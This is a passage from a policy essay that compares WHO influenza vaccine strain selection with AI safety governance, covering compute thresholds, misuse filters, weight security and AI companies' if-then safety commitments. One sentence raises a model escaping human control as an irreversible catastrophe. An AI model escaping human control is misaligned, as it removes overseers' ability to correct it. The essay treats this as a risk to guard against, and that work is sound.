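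More frequent decision points also help. Özaltın simulated the American committee choosing strains over about a month, with meetings held from four weeks to one week apart. Meeting more often raised the vaccine's benefit to society by up to 10%, because the committee could commit to each strain as soon as the evidence was good enough.

### WHO's postponement in 2019

On 21 February 2019 WHO recommended three of the four strains for the coming northern season and postponed the H3N2 choice. Two antigenically distinct groups of H3N2 were circulating. Most viruses worldwide belonged to subclade 3C.2a1b, but clade 3C.3a had been spreading since November. The Avian Flu Diary blog post *WHO Selects Fall H3N2 Flu Shot Component* (2019) reports that 3C.3a's share in the United States had risen from 18% to nearly 60% in a couple of months. It also reprints WHO's explanation that the experts wanted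 to understand how the two groups were distributed and needed time to develop suitable candidate viruses. CIDRAP reported that WHO had postponed a choice only once before, in 2003, also because of H3N2.

Four weeks later the experts chose A/Kansas/14/2017, from the spreading clade, 3C.3a. The right choice was still unclear, because the new data confirmed that the mix of viruses varied widely between regions, and 3C.2a1b remained in the majority overall. Ferret antibodies against the egg-grown Kansas virus worked well against 3C.3a viruses but hardly at all against 3C.2a1b.

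The choice was less reckless than it seems. Scott Hensley, a microbiologist at the University of Pennsylvania, pointed out that egg-grown vaccines from the broader 3C.2a group had performed poorly for two years, even against 3C.2a viruses. Clade 3C.3a did not seem to have this problem. In the worked example's terms, the alternative strain was not very effective even when it matched, so it was less attractive than its share of infections suggested.

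WHO advised countries to prepare for vaccine to arrive two to four weeks late. Manufacturers supported the postponement, but their international federation's *Statement on influenza vaccine supply in the 2019-20 Northern Hemisphere season* (IFPMA, 2019) called it unexpected. Taiwan expected a longer delay than WHO's estimate. Its vaccination campaign usually begins on 1 October, but in June the government announced that it would start in mid-to-late November with limited initial supplies, according to Avian Flu Diary's *More Signs Of Delayed Delivery Of 2019-20 Flu Vaccine* (2019).

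The chosen strain had a mixed record. ECDC (2020), the European Union's disease control agency, reported in July that laboratories had found the two groups in about equal proportions worldwide. After 1 February 2020, subgroups of 3C.2a1b prevailed in the United States, while 3C.3a and another 3C.2a1b subgroup dominated in Europe. By September, ECDC reported that 3C.2a1b had prevailed in many countries since February. The vaccine virus was antigenically distinct from the circulating 3C.2a viruses, and most H3N2 viruses in Canada did not belong to 3C.3a. Yet early Canadian estimates of the vaccine's effectiveness against H3N2 were fairly high. *Antigenic assessment of the H3N2 component* calls for more research to explain this and suggests that future vaccines should ideally contain both groups, as Kornish had proposed for such cases.

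WHO switched to a 3C.2a1b virus in its next recommendation, for the southern hemisphere's 2020 season, according to ECDC. The value of the extra month is hard to judge because nobody knows what the experts would have chosen in February 2019 if they had been unable to wait. Waiting certainly delayed some vaccine, and it revealed no clear winner because none existed.

### How often waiting would have paid

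Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *The Potential Benefits of Delaying Seasonal Influenza Vaccine Selections*, looked for past seasons in which a later choice would have helped. They searched for viruses that became dominant in winter, differed antigenically from the vaccine and became more common only after the February decision. They found two, an H3N2 subclade in 2014–15 and a B/Victoria clade in 2019–20, and used a model of US influenza transmission to estimate the effect of a better-matched vaccine in each season. They estimated that a new H3N2 strain in 2014–15 would have averted between 5,000 and 65,000 hospitalisations, but that a new B/Victoria strain in 2019–20 would have made no substantial difference.

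*The potential benefits of delaying seasonal flu vaccine selections* (Lee, Williams and Englund, 2023), an earlier version of the study, attributes the wide range to uncertainty about how much a match matters. The figure of 5,000 assumes that the vaccine is 1.28 times as effective against matched viruses as against mismatched ones, while the figure of 65,000 assumes that it is 10 times as effective. The lower end of the range has better support because its ratio comes from a systematic review of earlier research. Even with the ratio of 10, the new strain would have raised the vaccine's effectiveness against H3N2 only from 6% to 19%.

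The earlier version also described a season in which waiting would not have helped. The H1N1 subclade that dominated in 2018–19 differed from the vaccine virus, but it began to spread only after the season had started. In the model, preventing infections with one type of influenza left more people susceptible to the others. A better B/Victoria strain in 2019–20 achieved so little because extra H1N1 cases cancelled out the gain.

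These are best-case estimates. Lee and colleagues had surveillance data only for January and July, so they set the late decision in July, which they admit is unlikely to be feasible. They also assumed that the later vaccine would arrive on time and in the usual quantity.

Kissler and colleagues, most of whom work for Moderna, examined a three-month delay for H3N2 alone. Between 2011 and 2019, a delay would have revealed an antigenically distinct strain after three decisions, those of March 2012, September 2014 and September 2017. Only the 2014 delay would have made much difference, reducing hospitalisations and deaths by 15% to 20%. Each study therefore found one decision in most of a decade where waiting would have helped a great deal.

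With a ratio of 1.28, a mismatched vaccine in the worked example would be 39% effective instead of 20%, if a matched one is 50% effective. Committing to A would then protect 45.6 million people, while waiting for perfect information would still protect only 42.5 million. With current production methods, early commitment is usually right for influenza, although the power to defer is worth keeping for an occasional year. Faster production would weaken this conclusion, since waiting would mean losing fewer doses.

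### A slow AI measure and a fast one

The same arithmetic works for AI safety measures if we replace the number of doses with the share of a measure that is in place when training begins. Suppose training of the next frontier model starts in two years, and its most dangerous new ability will be in hacking with probability 0.6 or in biology with probability 0.4. A standing body can set a requirement now or wait for its next meeting in six months. These numbers are again invented, but the lead times are realistic.

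Securing the model's weights against a capable government takes, say, two years of steady work. The finished work prevents 50% of the expected harm, whichever ability turns out to be the dangerous one, because a thief could misuse either. If the body commits now, the work is finished on time. If it waits six months, only three-quarters of the work is finished, which prevents 37.5% of the harm. Evidence gathered in those six months could not make up the difference, because the body would order the same work whatever it learned.

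This probably understates the harm from waiting. Seventy-five million doses of vaccine protect three-quarters as many people as 100 million. But a data centre with three-quarters of its defences may stop far fewer than three-quarters of thieves, because a competent thief will look for the gap.

A filter against one kind of misuse takes about four months to build. Assume it prevents half of the harm if it covers the dangerous ability and none if it covers the other one. If the body requires a hacking filter now, with a 60% chance that hacking is the dangerous ability, it prevents 0.6 × 50 = 30% of the harm on average. If it waits six months, the developer still has eighteen months to do four months of work, so the filter will be ready in time. If the evidence available by then is right with probability q, waiting prevents 50q% of the harm on average. Waiting is therefore better than committing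 now if q exceeds 0.6, which means the evidence only has to be more accurate than the body's present guess.

| | Weight security | Filter against one misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented by committing now | 50% | 30% |
| Harm prevented by waiting, if the evidence is right 80% of the time | 37.5% | 40% |
| Harm prevented by waiting, if the evidence is always right | 37.5% | 50% |
| Accuracy needed for waiting to win | Even certainty is not enough | More than 60% |

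In practice, the case for waiting is even stronger for the filter. A developer does not need the filter until release, so the body can often wait for tests of the model itself.

Kornish's suggestion of including both options suits filters better than vaccines, because a developer can run two filters on the same model, whereas two vaccine strains compete for a fixed supply of eggs. Running both filters takes more engineering time and blocks more legitimate requests, such as those from biologists and security researchers. If these drawbacks are small, the body could require both filters immediately and would gain nothing by waiting. AI measures also don't have to be introduced together, as the strains in a vaccine do, so the body could postpone its decision on filters without delaying the secure data centre.

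The fourth premise is therefore true of measures that are slow to prepare and useful against many hazards, but not of quick, specific ones. A technical standard for one kind of misuse is specific but slow to prepare, which makes it the closest AI equivalent of a vaccine strain. Committing early risks spending three years on the wrong hazard, while waiting risks having no standard when the hazard that matters becomes obvious. The best course is probably to start simple draft standards for several hazards, as laboratories do with candidate viruses.

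### Needless rules, lasting harm and rivals

In the vaccine models, the committee has to choose something because influenza returns every winter. An AI body can also decide to require nothing, and it should consider doing so if the hazard may never arrive. Suppose the hazard would cause 100 units of harm and weight security costs 10 units. If the hazard arrives with probability h, committing now is worth 50h − 10. Waiting six months for perfect information is worth h × (37.5 − 10), or 27.5h, because the body then orders the work only if it is needed. Committing is better if h is greater than 0.44. If h is 0.3, waiting is better, even though weight security is slow to put in place.

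Six months of evidence will never be perfect, so the real threshold is lower, but it cannot be lower than 0.2, because below that the security costs more than it saves. The body can also commit in stages. It might first order a security design and the choice of a suitable site, then approve the expensive construction at a later meeting.

Averages also hide the worst outcomes. A bad influenza season ends, and most people can be vaccinated again the following year, whereas nobody can recover stolen weights once copies exist. Özaltın adapted the vaccine model for a cautious decision-maker by subtracting a penalty for results below a target:

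value = (1 − γ) × average benefit − γ × average shortfall below the target

Here γ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the decision-maker cares about bad results. With γ at 0.5 and a target of 40 million people protected, the accuracy needed to justify waiting in the vaccine example falls from 82% to 74%. Committing early leaves a 40% chance of making the wrong vaccine, and a cautious committee will give up some doses to reduce that chance.

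For weight security, caution instead favours committing early, because the worst outcome is a theft while the defences are unfinished, and waiting makes that more likely. Someone especially worried about irreversible harm therefore has a reason to commit early to broad protections, but not to everything, since a filter chosen too soon may miss the real hazard.

The other complication is that competing companies respond to the decision. *Optimal Design of the Seasonal Influenza Vaccine with Manufacturing Autonomy* models vaccine manufacturers that set their own production in response to the committee's choice, which affects how many people get vaccinated and when. AI developers have more freedom, since they also decide when the hazard arrives.

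If an authority makes one developer postpone training until its security is ready, a competitor outside the authority's reach can train a similar model with weaker defences, and a thief will prefer to steal that one. Delaying a release can fail for a similar reason. The best downloadable models are about three months behind the best closed ones, so a four-month delay to finish a filter could end after a downloadable model with the same ability has appeared. This is less of a problem if rivals learn partly by copying the outputs of released models, because the delay then slows them too. Otherwise, the deadline for a protection depends on the fastest developer outside the authority's reach.

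## When the choice is wrong: mismatched seasons and misdirected rules

A committee will sometimes choose wrongly even if it carefully weighs the drawbacks of waiting. The fifth premise is that such errors are tolerable and that the committee corrects them at a later meeting. WHO has had enough mismatched seasons, in which the circulating viruses differ antigenically from those in the vaccine, to test this premise for influenza. Three of the best-known mismatches had different causes.

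### Three mismatched seasons

When WHO's experts met in February 2003, they knew that a new H3N2 variant, A/Fujian/411/2002, was spreading, and they postponed the H3N2 decision for a month. Laboratories had grown the virus in dog kidney cells, which regulators did not accept as a starting point for vaccine. By March nobody had a suitable version grown in eggs, so WHO kept the old strain. Fujian-like viruses caused most of the next winter's H3N2 illness. An early survey of hospital staff in Colorado found little or no protection from the vaccine, but it counted every flu-like illness, whatever the cause. A later study there, limited to laboratory-confirmed influenza, found that the vaccine had prevented roughly half of cases among adults aged 50 to 64.

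The vaccine for 2004–05 contained a Fujian-like virus. *Influenza evolution and H3N2 vaccine effectiveness, with application to the 2014/2015 season* (Li and Deem, 2016) gives the vaccine's effectiveness in adults as 9%, but this figure depends on 40 unvaccinated people, six of whom caught influenza. If five had caught it instead of six, the estimate would have been negative.

The 2014–15 mismatch arose because the variant spread after WHO chose A/Texas/50/2012 in February 2014. Laboratories had samples of drifted viruses from the previous November and January, but these viruses were still rare. By winter they were common, and Li and Deem put the vaccine's effectiveness in adults at 14%. The UK Health Security Agency, in *Influenza in the UK, annual epidemiological report* (2026), attributes about 33,300 deaths in England to influenza that season, the most in any season since its series began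 in 2012. The mismatch was probably not the only reason, since H3N2 is usually hard on older people. WHO switched to a strain that matched the California variant, but Li and Deem found that another H3N2 cluster was already displacing that variant.

In 2025–26, subclade K of H3N2 emerged too late to be included in two consecutive influenza vaccines. WHO chose the northern strains in February 2025, and American scientists first identified subclade K in June, according to Maloney, Reeves and colleagues in *Interim Estimates of 2025–26 Seasonal Influenza Vaccine Effectiveness*. The variant began to spread quickly in July and August, according to Health Policy Watch's *WHO Updates Flu Vaccine in Response to Rapid Spread of New Variant*. When WHO chose the strains for the 2026 southern season on 26 September, subclade K was still too recent to include. A laboratory needs about eight weeks to prepare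 a candidate virus, so work would have had to start by the end of July, when there was little reason to single out this variant.

CIDRAP's *WHO updates all 3 viral strains* says researchers first reported on subclade K in October, when the northern vaccine was already in clinics. WHO adopted a matching strain on 27 February 2026. The FDA's advisers unanimously endorsed it in March, according to CIDRAP's *FDA vaccine advisers recommend adding subclade K to fall shots*.

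### How well the mismatched vaccine worked

Health agencies estimate effectiveness mainly from patients who seek care for a respiratory illness and have an influenza test. They compare the odds of vaccination among patients who test positive with the odds among those who test negative:

vaccine effectiveness = 1 − (odds among positive patients / odds among negative patients)

The table gives the official estimates for 2025–26, against all types of influenza. The American figures are interim and come from Maloney and colleagues. The British ones are from the UK Health Security Agency's end-of-season report, and its hospital figures cover England only.

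| Age | Outpatient visit, US | GP visit, UK | Hospital admission, US | Hospital admission, England |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children (UK: 2 to 17) | 38–41% | 52% | 41% | 68% |
| 18 to 64 | 36% | 32% | 29% | 22% |
| 65 and over | 30–41% | 21% | 31% | 29% |

One of the three American networks also produced lower estimates of vaccine effectiveness against outpatient visits, 14% for children and 24% for adults under 65, but it had too few patients to rule out the possibility that the vaccine had no effect.

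These percentages are less certain than they look. Among American adults in hospital, 37% of those with influenza and 40% of those without it were vaccinated, which the formula converts to an effectiveness of about 12%. Adjusting for age, place, date of illness and other differences raised it to 30%. Such adjustment is normal and necessary, but here it accounts for more than half of the estimate.

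Early estimates of vaccine protection also tend to be too high. Scotland's estimate of protection against hospital admission in children was 78% in December, 61% in February and 54% at the end of the season. Protection fades after vaccination, and the people most likely to catch influenza tend to catch it early, which makes the vaccinated and unvaccinated groups more alike later.

Even so, the vaccine did about as well in adults as H3N2 vaccines usually do. For 2004 to 2015, Huddleston and colleagues cite average effectiveness of 33% against H3N2, 61% against H1N1pdm09 and 54% against influenza B. *Interim 2025/26 influenza vaccine effectiveness estimates with immuno-epidemiological considerations* (Separovic, Sabaiduc and colleagues, 2026) found about 40% protection against H3N2 in Canada. The Canadian network tested 79 subclade K and similar viruses, and all were mismatched, according to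 CIDRAP's *Estimated effectiveness of this season’s flu vaccine against medically attended illness*.

A better match would have helped less than one might expect. Li and Deem compared the effectiveness of past H3N2 vaccines in healthy adults with a genetic distance, p. To find p, they looked at the five regions of HA where antibodies bind and took the one in which the largest share of amino acids differed between vaccine and circulating virus. The best-fitting line was:

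effectiveness = 0.466 − 2.417p

A perfect match (p = 0) therefore gives a predicted effectiveness of 47%. One change in a region of 21 amino acids reduces this to 35%, and four changes, as in 2014–15, reduce it to about zero. Measured effectiveness that season was slightly higher, at 14%.

### Why a mismatched vaccine still protects

Subclade K differed more from the vaccine virus in ferret tests than in tests of vaccinated people. In WHO's ferret tests, antibodies raised against the vaccine virus were eight times weaker against a subclade K virus, a difference of three antigenic units. *Influenza activity and estimated vaccine effectiveness during the 2025-2026 influenza season* reports that vaccinated people's antibody levels were only 1.62 times lower against subclade K than against the vaccine virus, a difference of 0.7 units.

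On Coudeville and colleagues' curve, someone with a titre of 40 has 75% protection. An eightfold drop in titre would reduce that to 17%, but a 1.62-fold drop reduces it to 62%. These figures are only an illustration, because the curve uses HI titres and the 2026 study measured neutralisation.

People's earlier infections probably explain much of the difference. *Seasonal vaccine-induced immunity shows preserved cross-reactivity to H3N2 subclade K in adults* found that adults had some antibodies against subclade K before vaccination. The vaccine doubled these antibodies and tripled those against a virus like the one in the vaccine. Separovic and colleagues suggest that imprinting, the lasting influence of a person's first influenza infections on later immune responses, may also have contributed.

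Earlier immunity cannot be the whole explanation, because it also protects the unvaccinated people in the comparison group. That may be one reason children, who have had the fewest infections, gained the most from the vaccine.

The UK Health Security Agency estimates that vaccination prevented about 104,000 hospital admissions and 7,100 deaths in England in 2025–26. If the vaccine did less to prevent infection than the agency assumes in its main model, the estimates fall to about 42,000 and 2,900. Even on the lower estimates, the mismatched vaccine was well worth having. Influenza caused an estimated 3,800 deaths in England that season, down from 9,700 the season before, so the severity of a flu season depends on more than vaccine match.

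### Correction takes longer than the next meeting

Partial protection is one reason WHO can tolerate a wrong choice. Others are that the epidemic subsides within months and that researchers measure the vaccine's effectiveness while people are still catching the virus. *Early influenza virus characterisation and vaccine effectiveness in England in autumn 2025* (Kirsebom, Thompson and colleagues, 2025) provided estimates for subclade K about a month after the English season began. The vaccine was about as effective as usual, at 72–75% in children and 32–39% in adults against emergency visits and hospital admissions. Health officials therefore had good reason to keep recommending it, and WHO's experts had evidence for their next decision.

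That next decision is never more than about seven months away, but people wait much longer for its benefits. Scientists identified subclade K in June 2025. The first northern doses with a matching strain were due in August 2026, 14 months later, and southern countries will have theirs in time for the 2027 season, nearly two years after the discovery. The southern hemisphere's 2026 vaccine lacked subclade K, but it still reduced hospital admissions for influenza by 37% in six Latin American and Caribbean countries, according to the *REVELAC-i Influenza Vaccine effectiveness Report* from PAHO, the WHO's regional office for the Americas.

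The fifth premise is therefore true of influenza in most years. In a season like 2014–15, the harm from a mismatch is hard to call "tolerable", and the correction may be out of date when it arrives.

### Compute thresholds

Lawmakers have already written AI rules around one prediction, only for the technology to develop differently. The rules used compute thresholds, which made good sense at the time. A developer knows roughly how much computation it will use before training begins, so the rule can apply from the start. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* gives three more reasons: large training runs need scarce chips and a lot of electricity, which governments can track; more computation had produced better models fairly predictably; and a high threshold spared small companies.

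The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. President Biden's executive order of 2023 used 10^26. A common approximation for the amount is:

training computation = 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model on a base model that uses 37 billion weights for each token and had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Pretraining the base model took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU threshold of 10^25. DeepSeek then trained it to reason at length before answering. If this additional training had used a tenth as much computation as pretraining, the total would still have been well below the threshold. In January 2025 R1 roughly matched o1, then one of OpenAI's best models,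 on tests of mathematics and programming.

Reasoning at run time is even harder for such a rule to catch, because it adds nothing to the training total. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) observes that many thresholds written before reasoning models appeared would have missed them, although they were plainly at the frontier.

Ball also describes the opposite error. The frontier moves quickly, so a fixed threshold covers more and more ordinary models and eventually burdens small companies that may be unable to comply. The same threshold can thus be too high for some models and too low for others.

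Governments have since changed some of these rules:

- President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office, in January 2025, as part of a wider change of policy.
- In July 2025 the European Commission issued guidelines that count later training, and the computation used to generate synthetic training data, towards the total. They left the threshold at 10^25. (The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold.)
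- California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, uses 10^26 and counts later training too. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and a state department has to review the definitions every year.

OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, so the EU's correction took about ten months, somewhat less than the influenza correction. It was also incomplete, because the guidelines, like SB 53, do not count computation at run time.

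Ball would regulate companies instead of models, which would cover everything a leading developer builds, including models that only its own staff use. California's revenue test partly does this. But a small company that reaches the frontier cheaply would escape both a revenue test and a compute threshold.

### What helps when the hazard is the wrong one

A compute threshold that misses a model provides not even partial protection, because none of the duties attached to it apply. A rule that covers the right models but targets the wrong danger can still protect partially, as when a standing body expects the next models to be dangerous in biology and they turn out to be dangerous in hacking.

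| Requirement | Value against hacking | Main cost of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Securing model weights | Almost all of it | Little |
| Containment during tests | Almost all of it | Little |
| Incident reporting | Most, unless the rule lists only biological incidents | Little |
| Monitoring accounts for misuse | Some, since staff and systems exist but look for the wrong signs | Weeks of rebuilding |
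| Filtering answers about biology | None | Refusals to legitimate biologists |
| Removing dangerous biology from training data | None | A less useful model for some researchers |
| Evaluating knowledge of biology | None | Testers' time and false reassurance |

The measures at the top restrict access to the model or help people notice any kind of problem. Most of the safeguards that Ball lists for frontier developers are similarly general, such as watching for illicit requests and giving governments models to test before release. The narrow measures still have some value, because a company that has built one filter can probably build the next one faster, much as a vaccine factory can switch strains.

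False reassurance may be the most serious harm in the table. If the official test covers only biology, a developer can pass it and release a model with dangerous hacking skills, and its customers may take the result as a sign that the model is generally safe. A body could reduce this risk by requiring a brief check in every major field and a thorough one where it expects trouble.

Coverage also matters more for AI than for influenza. Vaccinated people are less likely to infect others, so some of the benefit reaches the unvaccinated. The UK Health Security Agency's estimate of hospital admissions prevented fell by 60% when it assumed less protection against infection, so this indirect effect is probably large.

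With AI, protection in one place can move the harm elsewhere. Suppose two equally capable models each attract half of all criminals, and a rule covers only the first. The safeguards it requires stop half of the criminals who try that model. If those criminals give up, the rule prevents a quarter of the harm. If they all switch to the second model, it prevents none. A requirement that applies to most capable models may therefore prevent more harm than a nearly perfect one that applies to half of them.

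### No next season and no control group

WHO's experts can count on another season to do better. An AI body could also meet again six months after a failure, but a better requirement would come too late if someone had used a model to start a deadly pandemic, or if a model had escaped human control for good. Other AI harms are more like influenza. Fraud and ordinary hacking cause many separate losses, and defenders can use what they learn from each wave against the next. The fifth premise holds reasonably well for those harms, but fails for any hazard whose first serious instance could be a catastrophe.

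A body that sets AI rules would struggle to learn whether they had worked, even for the milder harms. Maloney and colleagues had data on 142,494 patients and a laboratory test that identified influenza, and they could compare vaccinated people with unvaccinated people who faced the same viruses. A frontier AI rule applies to a handful of companies at once, and no test can identify a disaster that the rule prevented.

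The absence of disasters is weak evidence about whether a rule works. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 5% a year without a rule and 2.5% with it. The chance of a decade without a catastrophe would then be 60% without the rule and 78% with it. After ten quiet years, the rule's supporters and opponents could both reasonably claim to have been right.

Smaller measurements are possible. A developer could pay skilled testers to attack a model with its safeguards off and then on, to see how much each safeguard hinders them. That resembles a vaccine trial more than a measure of effectiveness in the population, because real criminals may have more time, different skills and access to other models. An authority could also compare incident rates between companies that a rule covers and those it doesn't. But if the rule requires covered companies to report incidents, they will probably report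 more of them, so a rule that works could appear to make things worse.

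## Promises made before the hazard appears: pandemic triggers and if-then commitments

WHO also has to prepare for an animal influenza virus that begins to spread among people. This could happen at any time, and the first outbreak could be catastrophic, with no mild season for the experts to learn from first. They therefore prepare for many such viruses without ordering vaccine against any of them, and rely on governments and manufacturers to agree beforehand on what will happen if one starts to spread. Since 2023, AI companies have made similar conditional promises about safety. These promises avoid much of the problem with the third premise because nobody has to forecast which danger will come first, but somebody must still be able to tell when the condition has been met.

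### Candidate viruses for pandemics that may never happen

At the meetings where they choose seasonal strains, experts also review influenza viruses from birds, pigs and other animals. If one of these viruses has infected people and existing candidate vaccine viruses no longer match it, the experts can recommend a new candidate. A laboratory then prepares one much as it would for a seasonal strain. If the original is one of the deadly bird viruses, the laboratory also removes the part of HA that makes the virus so destructive. It then tests the candidate for safety and stores it. The experts are not asking anyone to start manufacturing. Governments decide whether to use the candidate for a trial batch or a small stockpile, and usually they do neither.

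In February 2026 WHO recommended an updated vaccine candidate for H9N2, a bird virus, because the virus had changed slightly. Health Policy Watch reported that six countries had recorded 25 human infections with animal influenza viruses since the previous September, including 14 H9N2 infections detected in China. Most of the 25 people had been in direct contact with animals, and there was no evidence that they had infected one another. In its summary for the weeks around the meeting, WHO rated the public health risk from such viruses as low and sustained spread among people as unlikely.

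The experts don't recommend a candidate vaccine for every virus they consider. At the same meeting, they decided that H5N5, another bird flu virus, did not yet justify one, although it had killed a person in Washington State three months earlier.

A stored candidate saves the eight weeks or so it takes to prepare one from nothing, which could be most of a pandemic wave. If a candidate has a 1% chance of ever being needed, it is worth making as long as it costs less than a hundredth of what those weeks would be worth. It should easily meet that test, since the work occupies one laboratory and the weeks could save many thousands of lives. According to *Development and Characterization of Candidate Vaccine Viruses against High Pathogenicity Avian Influenza* (2026), the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has developed dozens of candidates for H5 viruses alone over two decades. H5 viruses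 have infected more than 1,000 people in that time and killed about half of them, but have never caused a pandemic.

The stock may still not include the virus that causes the next pandemic. Most preparation before 2009 was for H5N1, which came from birds, but the 2009 pandemic virus came from pigs. Laboratories had to make new candidate vaccine viruses after the outbreak had begun, and the first were ready in late May, about a month after scientists identified the pandemic virus.

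### The vaccine contracts of 2009

Several European countries had gone further than storing candidates. They had signed contracts, sometimes called sleeping contracts, under which manufacturers would reserve capacity and deliver vaccine once WHO declared a pandemic. Britain signed with GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) and Baxter in 2007. The European Union had also licensed "mock-up" vaccines based on H5N1, so that a manufacturer could swap in the real pandemic virus and get approval quickly.

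In 2009, WHO used a six-phase scale on which phase 6 meant a pandemic. WHO defined phase 6 by how widely the virus had spread, regardless of how ill people became. Phase 5 required sustained outbreaks in at least two countries in one WHO region, and phase 6 also required them in a country in another region. WHO declared phase 6 on 11 June 2009, with nearly 30,000 confirmed cases in 74 countries.

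The illness turned out to be fairly mild for most people, and critics asked why WHO had set off such large purchases. They noticed that in early May, about a month before the declaration, WHO had removed the phrase "enormous numbers of deaths and illness" from a description of pandemics on its website. In June 2010 an investigation in the *BMJ*, a medical journal, reported that drug manufacturers had paid some of the experts who helped write WHO's earlier pandemic guidance. WHO had also kept the names of its emergency committee members secret.

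WHO correctly said in its defence that the phrase had never been part of the formal definition. In May 2009 several governments, including Britain's and Japan's, had also pressed WHO to consider severity before declaring a pandemic. An international review committee chaired by Harvey Fineberg (2011) found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced the decision, but criticised WHO for having no consistent measure of severity and for explaining the website change badly. That seems fair. The trigger worked as written, but the people paying for the vaccine thought they had agreed to different terms.

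The contracts did not deliver vaccine in time, since a contract can reserve a buyer's place in the queue but can't make the vaccine virus grow faster. Britain began vaccinating on 21 October, 19 weeks after the declaration. The first wave had peaked in July, and the second was peaking as the first doses were given.

Governments also ended up with far too much vaccine. France had ordered 94 million doses, enough to give most of the population two each. Trials then showed that one dose was enough for most adults. Demand was also low, with fewer than one in ten French people wanting the vaccine. France cancelled 50 million doses in January 2010. Deirdre Hine's official review of the British response (2010) found that Britain's contract with Baxter had a break clause but its contract with GSK did not, so the government had to negotiate its way out of the GSK contract.

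### A share of vaccine that does not exist yet

Poorer countries complained instead that they had no place in the queue for vaccines. In 2007 Indonesia had stopped sending H5N1 samples to WHO's laboratories because foreign companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians might not be able to afford. In the 2009 pandemic WHO eventually distributed 78 million donated doses to 77 countries, but most arrived too late to do much good.

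WHO's member states responded in 2011 with the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. A manufacturer that wants pandemic viruses from the GISRS network must first sign a contract. A vaccine manufacturer must make at least two of six promises, such as donating a share of its future pandemic vaccine to WHO, reserving a share for WHO at an affordable price, or licensing its technology to manufacturers in developing countries. The standard share is 10%, negotiable between 5% and 20%. It applies to vaccine as it leaves the factory, so WHO does not have to wait until rich countries' orders are filled. Manufacturers also pay towards the network's upkeep every year, whether or not there is a pandemic.

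Nobody knows whether these promises will be kept, because there has been no influenza pandemic since 2011. The most likely problem is that a government will not let vaccine leave the country. In 2009 the Australian government had CSL, a domestic manufacturer, supply Australians before exporting doses to the United States.

Under the framework, manufacturers get the viruses they need in exchange for their promise, and WHO holds a signed contract. Both features matter a good deal for AI. With GSK the roles were reversed. Its customers had made the promise and GSK held the contract, which is why Britain could not simply change its mind.

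### What a trigger needs

The events of 2009 suggest four requirements for a promise of this kind. First, the condition must be clear and must be the one people care about. "Sustained spread in two regions" was clear, but it left out severity. Second, whoever decides whether the condition has been met must have no stake in the answer and must be seen to have none. WHO did harm here by keeping its committee secret. Third, the action must be specific enough for people to prepare for it, such as a contract for a stated number of doses. Fourth, there must be a way to stand down when the danger proves smaller than expected. WHO did not declare the pandemic over until August 2010, long after governments had started to cancel orders.

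A trigger does not shorten the lead time. If a safeguard takes four months to put in place and the trigger is met today, the developer must either stop work on the model or continue for four months without the safeguard.

### If-then commitments for AI

An if-then commitment is a promise to take a stated measure if a stated capability or event appears. For example, a developer might promise not to release a model that could seriously help a person with basic scientific training make a biological weapon unless the model has filters that are hard to get around. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares AI companies' policies and lists, as a common feature, a promise to halt development if a dangerous capability arrives before the safeguards do. Without such a promise, a developer could keep an if-then commitment to a slow measure by starting to build it only after the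 capability appears, when it is already needed.

Anthropic published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with ASL-2 for existing models and ASL-3 for the next, more dangerous ones. Anthropic (2026) later explained that it had left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined because it could not yet tell what safeguards models at those levels would need. The company promised not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures that would keep the risk acceptable, which implied a pause if the measures were not ready.

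The ASL-3 commitment is the best evidence that the method can work. In October 2024 Anthropic published a non-binding outline of the safeguards it was preparing, including filters on requests and answers and tighter control of access to the model's weights. It applied the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 as a precaution, although it was not sure that its new model had crossed the threshold. The outline served the same purpose as a stored candidate virus, because most of the design work was finished before anyone knew whether it would be needed.

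The first version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from December 2023, graded models from low to critical risk in several fields. OpenAI (2023) said it would release only models that scored "medium" or below, and would continue to develop only those that scored "high" or below. Both rules applied to the score after safeguards.

Google DeepMind followed in May 2024 with its *Frontier Safety Framework*. It named "critical capability levels" and described planned tests that would warn before a model reached one. If a model triggered a warning before the right safeguards were ready, the company would pause further development or release, or introduce more precise tests. The last option made this promise looser than the other two.

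### How the promises changed

The *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which OpenAI revised in April 2025, requires sufficient safeguards before release for a model with High capability, and during development too for one with Critical capability. An internal group advises on whether the safeguards are sufficient, but the company's leadership can reject its advice. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models with appropriate safeguards, having previously ruled out anything above medium. The old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, so this change was smaller than it sounds. The more important change was a clause under which OpenAI might lower its own requirements if another company released a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would announce the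 adjustment publicly.

OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk, relying instead on its terms of service, which restrict political campaigning and lobbying. Google DeepMind came to the opposite conclusion from much the same evidence and added harmful manipulation to its own list of risks five months later, in September 2025.

Google's other revisions were mixed. In February 2025 it began requiring a governance body to approve a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough, before releasing a model that had reached a critical level. It also wrote that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. In September it extended safety-case reviews to large-scale internal use of models with advanced abilities in AI research.

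Anthropic made the largest change when it replaced its policy with Version 3.0 on 24 February 2026 and dropped the pause commitment. The company gave several reasons. The capability thresholds had turned out to be "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial it supported had not settled the question. Governments had done less about AI safety than it had hoped. And some of the highest safeguards, such as protecting model weights against the most capable states, might be impossible for one company to achieve.

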